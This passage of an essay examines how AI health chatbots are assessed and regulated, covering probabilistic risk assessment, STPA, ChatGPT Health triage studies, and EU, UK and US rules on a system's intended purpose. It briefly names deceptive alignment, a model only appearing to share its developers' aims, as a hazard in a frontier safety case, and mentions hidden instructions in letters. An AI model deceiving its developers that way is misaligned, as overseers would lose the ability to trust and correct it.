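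Thresholds also leave out smaller harms. One definition of catastrophe quoted in the same paper requires billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. If one in a million medicine questions led to a serious injury and people asked ten million a day (both figures invented), the chatbot would injure about 3,650 people a year. These injuries would be scattered across hospitals, and tests for catastrophic capabilities would not detect them.

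Probabilistic risk assessment covers both large and small harms by estimating the probability and severity of chains of events. Nuclear engineers use it to identify which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the things it can act on. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

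Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands because AI lacks the long failure records that pumps and valves have, and because nobody can split a neural network into parts with known failure rates. The uncertainty grows quickly along a chain of events. Suppose an assessor places each of three probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100: that ibuprofen is dangerous for the user, that the chatbot wrongly approves it, and that the user then comes to harm. The overall probability is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so a million such questions a year would lead to between one and 1,000 injuries. The assessment is still useful because it shows which of the three guesses to replace with a measurement, but a single figure on a report card could hide the range.

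Analysts can also apply STPA to the developer itself. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that companies mention workshops and expert discussions in their safety frameworks but describe no systematic method of identifying hazards. He maps the people and software meant to control a model inside a company, and looks for ways their actions could come too late or have no effect. A small team can apply the method. He cites a Google pilot on service reliability in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

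An analysis of this kind could examine whether a doctor who finds a dangerous answer about ibuprofen can delay a release, or whether the doctor's complaint reaches the release team a month later. It would not estimate how often the chatbot gives such an answer. It also leaves out the patient if the analyst draws the system boundary around the company, as Mylius does in his example.

A safety case for a frontier model, one of the most capable general models, could bring all this evidence together. But a safety case is about a stated use, and a frontier model has none, so the example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* takes as its main goal that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It then argues that the developer has controlled two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and help with chemical, biological, radiological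 or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers development, release and the period after release.

The paper criticises many existing safety cases for frontier models for concentrating on tests shortly before release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The criticism seems right, but starting safety work earlier wouldn't give a general-purpose chatbot a defined intended use. Even if a developer proved that its model will never contribute to a catastrophe, that wouldn't show that the model's answers about ibuprofen are safe.

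### ChatGPT Health, a general chatbot with a health purpose

OpenAI has moved towards giving its chatbot a narrower purpose. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 January, describes a dedicated part of ChatGPT for health and wellness. Users can connect medical records and Apple Health data, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced a wider US release in July. A user who connects their records might therefore ask about ibuprofen without having to remember the ulcer.

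Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested whether ChatGPT Health sends people to the right level of care. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department.

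The results below cover the 30 descriptions for which the doctors accepted only one answer.

| Correct level of care | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 48.4% |

For people who could stay at home, most of ChatGPT Health's errors were harmless advice to book an appointment. Its errors in emergencies were much more serious, because it told patients to wait in 33 of 64 responses. But those responses came from only four descriptions of two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It underestimated the asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it made no such error in 128 responses.

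Adding these 128 responses to the original 64 would reduce the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither number is the error rate for emergencies in general, since nobody has specified which emergencies the product should handle or in what proportions. The asthma result is worrying whatever the proportions, because ChatGPT Health sometimes pointed out an early sign of respiratory failure in its explanation, then advised the patient to wait anyway.

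The study also tested a crisis banner that links to a suicide helpline. In one test, a 27-year-old patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. In further tests, it appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. This is a poor result for a content-policy safeguard, and it shows that giving a chatbot more of a patient's record doesn't automatically make it safer.

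An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" because health conversations in ChatGPT don't typically unfold as they did in the study. The researchers had required each answer to be one of four letters. They considered the test fairly generous, since real users often leave out symptoms that the written descriptions included.

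Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of OpenAI's objection. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they used other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In one experiment with an asthma case of their own, three of five models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 responses when they had to choose a lettered option, but in all 25 when they could answer freely. The other two recommended it every time in both formats.

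The result went the other way when they gave six models the original study's 60 descriptions.

| Description | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 descriptions | Emergencies underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and exam-style rules | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

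Every free-text answer scored as an underestimate had recommended same-day care. The scale had no such option, so these answers went into the category for 24 to 48 hours. In addition, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report, which a test with one message and one reply can't score properly. The reference answers were also open to dispute. When a doctor reviewed 15 of the hardest cases, the doctor's own choice fell within the accepted range for only six.

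OpenAI is therefore right that the format matters, but these experiments don't show that ChatGPT Health does better in real conversations, because they used other models and free text didn't consistently help. A proper purpose statement would have settled much of the argument in advance. It might read: "Asks an adult with new symptoms up to five questions, then advises emergency care now, care today, care within a week, or care at home." A tester would then let the product ask its questions, include a same-day category, and choose a mix of emergencies that matches how often adults have each one.

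OpenAI's descriptions of the product's purpose are open to interpretation. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote the company's aim for the product to recommend "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which fairly describes triage. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. A spokesperson responded that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A user could reasonably take advice to stay at home as a substitute for seeing a doctor.

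The February results may also be out of date. In June, OpenAI claimed that its free default model now performs about as well as its most advanced ones on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, an independent comparison of answers to respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Four in 50 is much better than 33 in 64, but the questions were different and ChatGPT-5.5 is not the same product as ChatGPT Health.

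*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 responses that underestimated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23, so asking them how sure they were would not have caught these errors.

### Where the two analyses need each other

A chatbot's provider can't write a purpose statement for every use, but it can write one for each use that is common and dangerous. Samples of real conversations would help it identify these uses. For health, the list might start with urgent symptoms, combinations of medicines, and hospital letters. The provider could then derive hazards and tests for each use much as Plain Letter's developers did, and keep its capability tests for harms that analyzing the intended uses would not reveal.

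Plain Letter's developers, in turn, depend on the model's provider for work that only it can do well. They need to know how the model responds to hidden instructions in a letter or to a patient who mentions suicide, and they need warning before the model changes. They also need their own tests, because the same model may behave differently with their instructions and patients. *SIM-UT* (2026) shows one way to combine the two kinds of testing. It tested ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model, on the tasks of three health chatbots that people use on WhatsApp: respiratory screening in India, hearing support in South Africa and diabetes coaching in Kenya. It simulated more than 5,000 turns of conversation in several languages, with simulated users modelled on each service's real ones.

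The products also affect each other through their users. When Plain Letter replies to the ibuprofen question with a pharmacist's number at midnight, some patients will paste the letter into ChatGPT and ask again. Plain Letter's records will show a correct refusal, even if the chatbot then approves the tablet. Plain Letter's developers should add this case to their hazard table and test the questions it most often refuses on the chatbots patients are likely to use. If the answers are often wrong, giving patients the number of a night-time advice line would help them more than a stricter refusal.

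## How regulators read the purpose of systems that can do many things

A provider can call its chatbot a general assistant while thousands of people ask it about chest pain. A regulator then has to decide whether the chatbot's legal purpose is set by the provider's documents or by what the system actually does. The legal definitions of intended purpose use the documents. This works for a thermometer, which has few other uses, but a language model can do many things that no document mentions, and it sometimes does them against its instructions.

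In Britain and the United States, how regulators read a system's purpose can determine whether it is a medical device. In the EU, it can also determine whether the provider must carry out the risk management and testing that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

### Broad descriptions in the EU

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers listed uses, including recruitment, credit checks and education. Both depend on the system's intended purpose, so they are hard to apply to a system offered for almost any use.

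The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) propose determining a system's intended purpose from everything the provider publishes or signs, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies and sales materials. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies especially where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

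The maker of a hypothetical writing assistant advertises it for "every task in your office". The assistant can rank job applicants from their CVs, and the maker's materials don't rule this out. Under the draft, the assistant would be high-risk even if the maker had never thought about recruitment.

The maker might then add "not for recruitment" to its terms of service but keep a video on its website in which a manager gives the assistant twelve CVs and asks for the best three. The exclusion would not help, because the draft treats an exclusion merely stated in the terms as insufficient when the provider's examples or product positioning promote the use. The maker would have to remove the video and describe the limit clearly and consistently in all its materials.

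This is still mainly a test of what the provider publishes. Under the draft's general principles, an exclusion can count even if the assistant doesn't refuse CVs. A provider that repeats the exclusion everywhere could probably keep its assistant out of the high-risk class even if the assistant ranks applicants whenever somebody asks, and the ranking would then be misuse.

Human oversight doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category either. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the draft treats oversight as a duty for high-risk systems. The Act exempts some systems with listed uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

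The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July, and on 20 November Legal 500 reported that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version.

The high-risk rules will also take effect later than planned. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A system already on the market when its date arrives generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. A provider could therefore launch early to avoid them, but a product built on a language model may not go long without such a change.

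### When a customer changes the purpose

The maker of a general system often doesn't know what its customers will build with it. Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this by moving the provider's duties to whoever changes the purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency buys the writing assistant, which its maker has properly excluded from recruitment, and adds a system prompt that scores applicants. The agency has turned a system that was not high-risk into one that is, so it takes on a provider's obligations, even though the prompt may be only a few sentences long. A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one that remains high-risk.

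The agency, as the new provider, now has to analyse a model it did not train. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation for a compliance assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the agency targeted access for testing.

But the original provider owes none of this help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That seems fair to a maker that gave an honest warning. It is much worse for the job applicants, because an agency that ignores the warning has to do the safety analysis with the least information. The amended Act separately requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components, but a maker that has forbidden the use of its system for recruitment has little reason to sign one.

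Boine and Rolnick objected in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, that a law built around purpose does not fit general-purpose systems. The Commission's draft partly confirms this, because it can fit a general system into the law only by assigning it purposes that the provider never chose. A provider of a broadly presented chatbot would then have to manage the risks of recruitment, credit, education and much else, which is the endless task Khlaaf warned about. It would be easier for the provider to write a long list of exclusions, which could narrow the documents without narrowing the product.

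The objection is weaker now, because the Act as adopted has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, whatever anyone uses the model for. These duties can help the recruitment agency understand what it has bought, but the agency can't learn from them whether its scores are fair.

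### An EU test that also looks at capability

The EU no longer relies on intended purpose alone for two kinds of output. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Few providers of image generators state either output as an intended purpose, so a ban based only on intended purpose would miss most of the tools that can produce them.

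A provider therefore breaks the ban if the system is intended to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A general image generator that turns a photo of a colleague into a nude image on request could meet the second condition, even if its terms of use prohibit this.

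The EU regulation's recitals give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They also list usage restrictions, but William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) concludes that a provider relying only on contractual terms would find it hard to show that its safeguards are adequate. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

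The Omnibus similarly uses both purpose and effect to identify safety components. A component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a lift more convenient is not normally a safety component. But if its failure could endanger somebody, for example by opening the doors between floors, it is a safety component whatever the provider intended.

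### Two products at the Airlock workshop

The UK's MHRA works through regulatory problems with makers of medical AI in a programme called the AI Airlock. On 5 February 2026, it brought together companies, clinicians, patient representatives, NHS staff and other experts to discuss the purpose of products based on language models, using two real products as examples. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views and is expressly not a statement of the agency's policy.

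Numan, a digital healthcare company, brought Nu, an AI health coach that it offers as a wellness tool, not a medical device. It planned to have Nu explain customers' blood test results to them. TORTUS, whose staff carried out the study of GPT-4's clinical notes described earlier, brought software that listens to consultations and drafts notes and letters. TORTUS declares this software as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, and wanted to know when help with documentation becomes help with diagnosis.

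The delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it used or interpreted a customer's medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or explicitly claimed to do so. They gave great weight to personalised data and to context. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

They also listed wording that tends to signal a medical purpose:

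| Kind of signal | Examples |
|---|---|
| Verbs | Alleviate, analyse, assess, diagnose, estimate, evaluate, prescribe, reduce, screen |
| Words for a condition | Abnormality, disease, disorder, syndrome |
| Outputs | A change of dose, a risk prediction linked to a condition, a change of treatment |

The delegates thought a single word was not enough to determine a product's purpose, because "analyse" could describe a sleep tracker or a cancer test. They wanted regulators to also consider who uses the product and who makes the decision.

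Their view of the model's own wording is harder to defend. They thought "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device, whereas "You may have this disease" leaves the decision to the user and would not suggest medical advice. A developer could get the second wording by adding one line to the system prompt, and a frightened patient might react the same way to both. Existing UK guidance also conflicts with their view for products that patients use themselves, because even an indicative diagnosis may count as allowing "direct diagnosis", which puts a device in a higher class.

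The delegates were much stricter about disclaimers. They considered a line such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient when the product gives definitive answers, and suggested that the product's status should depend on what it actually does and the risks it poses. They wanted technical limits instead, such as restricting replies to set uses, turning off diagnostic output in non-clinical tools, and sending users to a professional when they enter something high-risk. They also warned against names like "Clinical Companion" for tools that are not clinical.

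For TORTUS, the delegates worried more about over-reliance than about wording, because clinicians may stop checking notes as the software becomes more accurate. Closer links to patients' electronic records would make an unnoticed error more serious.

### Strict limits and the chatbot next door

The delegates saw that their own remedy, strict limits, could drive people away from the tools that regulators can control. Nu's customers, like Plain Letter's patients, can take a refused question to a general-purpose chatbot.

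Whether this makes people less safe depends on how many leave and how often the alternative gives harmful advice. Suppose 1,000 customers ask questions outside a coach's purpose. Without limits, the coach would give harmful advice to 3% of them, or 30 people. With limits, it would give harmful advice to none of them, but some would ask a chatbot that gives harmful advice 5% of the time. If 700 do, 35 people receive harmful advice, so the limits have made things worse. If only 400 do, 20 people receive it, so the limits have helped. These figures are invented, and the workshop report has no real ones. A company could collect some of them by asking customers what they did after a refusal.

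The delegates strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, so that patients would rely on regulated sources. This would remove the competition but also a lot of useful answers, and it would be hard to enforce because the MHRA's device rules don't apply to products that are not devices. Numan, which took part, might well gain users from such a restriction.

Some of their smaller proposals look more practical. A company whose product is close to the boundary could publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a medical device and how the company prevents function creep. The agency could not enforce the statement, but outsiders could check the product against it. Users could also have a way to report products that operate outside their intended purpose, much as security researchers report software flaws.

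### How MHRA draws the line for note-takers

MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026) gives the agency's own view of products like TORTUS's. The technology inside a product does not determine its intended purpose, so a note-taker is not a medical device merely because it contains a language model that could diagnose. Six of the agency's nine invented examples show how this works:

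| What the product does | How the manufacturer presents it | Medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to check | As administrative help | No |
| Produces exactly the same summary | As something that guides diagnosis and treatment planning | Yes |
| Adds optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | As administrative help, with disclaimers, although sales materials discuss the insights | Yes |
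| Suggests billing-style clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | As help with coding | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record for a clinician to edit | As administrative help | No |
| Decides on follow-up tests and orders them without a clinician | As an agent that acts by itself | Yes |

The first two rows describe identical software, and only the advertising makes one of them a device, so a medical claim can be enough to bring a product under the device rules. In the third row, the manufacturer denies a medical purpose but has built a feature that serves one. MHRA bases its decision on the feature despite the denial, so a disclaimer can't exempt a product with such a feature.

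Whether the example covers the codes in the fourth row depends on how the software chooses them. If the doctor says "asthma", the software may look up the code for asthma. The example would not cover software that worked out from a description of wheezing that the patient had asthma, because this goes beyond matching words to a list.

Once a product counts as a medical device, its function also affects how much scrutiny it gets. Software that allows direct diagnosis, for example by calculating the probability of a disease so that a doctor can choose a treatment, belongs in Class IIa, and an approved body must certify it. Many other devices of this kind would be in Class I, where the manufacturer can declare compliance itself, as TORTUS does.

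The guidance does not cover Plain Letter, because it doesn't listen to speech, but the discharge-letter example is close enough to be useful. Plain Letter also adds no medical information of its own. But a clinician checks the draft letter in the example, while nobody at the hospital checks Plain Letter's rewrite before a patient acts on it. Its developers could reasonably argue that it is not a device, but they should ask the agency before relying on that. An advertisement promising that it "helps you manage your condition" would weaken their argument considerably.

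MHRA also says that misuse and unintended outputs do not inherently create a new intended purpose, so a note-taker that once invents a diagnosis doesn't become a diagnostic device. But manufacturers have to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and consider what a reasonable user would expect from how the product is presented. They should also reduce risks through design or other protective measures before relying on warnings, which the agency ranks as the weakest control.

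Under this approach, a general-purpose chatbot whose provider makes no medical claims would not become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a broadly presented system that excludes no uses acquires the high-risk purposes by default. The two rules concern different legal questions, and the Commission's guidelines don't change the definition of a medical device. Still, a provider could safely leave a use unmentioned in the UK that it would need to exclude in the EU.

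### The American position

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on software that supports clinical decisions and one on low-risk wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA commissioner presented them as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although neither document specifically mentions AI. The agency also skipped the usual public comment period, even though the changes were more than minor.

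*Digital Health Policy*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, nevertheless describes the documents as addressing technologies that include wearables and AI "chatbots". The documents can cover chatbots without mentioning AI, because rules about what software does can apply to a chatbot like any other program. But the provider of a general-purpose chatbot has to work out its position from rules and examples that were not specifically about AI.

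The decision-support guidance helps developers tell whether their software falls under an exclusion in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, clinicians must be able to review and understand the software's recommendations independently. A hospital's prescribing assistant might meet this condition by showing a doctor its reasons. A provider would find it hard to use the exclusion for a chatbot that tells patients what to do, because patients are not clinicians.

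The wellness policy is the more natural route for a consumer product, but the same firm notes that such a product must avoid claims that imply diagnosis or treatment. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises companies to align the intended use, claims, user experience and marketing, and to avoid features that could imply diagnosis or medical management. A company could market a coach like Nu as a wellness tool in the United States and still fall outside the policy if the app marked a blood result in red and suggested a treatment.

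This advice comes from lawyers, who tend to be cautious, and it doesn't show how often the FDA would act against such a product. The January guidance also changed less than some commentators thought. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) describes most of the new material as tighter definitions and more examples, with real policy changes in only a couple of places. The guidance may make it easier to sell a low-risk wellness app, but it offers much less certainty to a company whose product discusses wellness with some users and chest pain with others.

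### Whether the words or the function should decide

Relying on the provider's statement lets the provider know the rules before it builds anything, so it can choose a purpose, collect evidence for it and plan a budget. If regulators classified products by function alone, a provider might learn only after release that its note-taker counted as a diagnostic device because the model had added diagnoses of its own to some notes.

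A test based only on function would also need a threshold. Suppose a note-taker adds an unrequested diagnosis to 1 note in 2,000. At 40,000 notes a week, that is 20 diagnoses. It would be odd to call the product a diagnostic device for something it does in 0.05% of notes, but 20 diagnoses a week are too many to ignore. Setting a threshold is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because even a tiny share of its conversations could contain more medical advice than a busy clinic gives in a year.

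If regulators judged a product only by its stated purpose, a company could avoid requirements through careful wording. Suppose two companies sell the same health coach. One advertises that it "interprets your blood results", and the other that it "supports your wellness journey". Both coaches tell a customer that her iron is low and that she may need tablets. The honest company would have to gather clinical evidence and its competitor would not, even though the customer takes the same tablets in both cases.

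MHRA's approach to note-takers avoids the worst of this. It holds manufacturers to their medical claims and also counts medical features they deliberately built, regardless of any disclaimer. It is weaker for a well-known capability that nobody built deliberately, as is largely the case with medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot.

The EU's ban on intimate images offers a possible model for that case, because it depends on what the provider could foresee and what it did to prevent it. A provider can act on both before release, and can't avoid responsibility by adding a sentence to its terms of service. But a regulator can prohibit a chatbot from generating nude images of colleagues outright because nobody has a legitimate need for them, whereas medical advice is often useful. A similar rule for health would have to specify which requests a chatbot must refuse, when it must ask a question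 before answering, and how many errors are acceptable in its other answers.

A 2025 proposal for medical language models suggests where to begin. Instead of starting with the model and listing everything it can do, the regulator starts with a user and a use, and reasons backward to the risks. Here is how that might work for one sentence from a model, "Your haemoglobin is slightly low":

| User and use | Main risk | What the regulator might require |
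|---|---|---|
| A GP preparing for an appointment | The GP overlooks a sharp fall since the last test | The earlier results beside the sentence |
| A patient reading results at home | The patient treats "slightly" as reassurance and ignores bleeding | A question about symptoms before the explanation |
| An insurer setting a premium | The applicant pays more because of a temporary illness | A bar on this use, or evidence that the pricing is fair |

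The model and the sentence are the same in every row, so testing the model alone would not distinguish the rows. The provider's wording doesn't decide the result either, since a patient can misread "slightly" whether the product is labelled "wellness" or "medical". This makes the method useful for a product like Nu, where the regulator can find out who the customers are and what the product is planned to do. For a general-purpose chatbot, the regulator would first need the provider's conversation logs to know which users and uses to include in the table.
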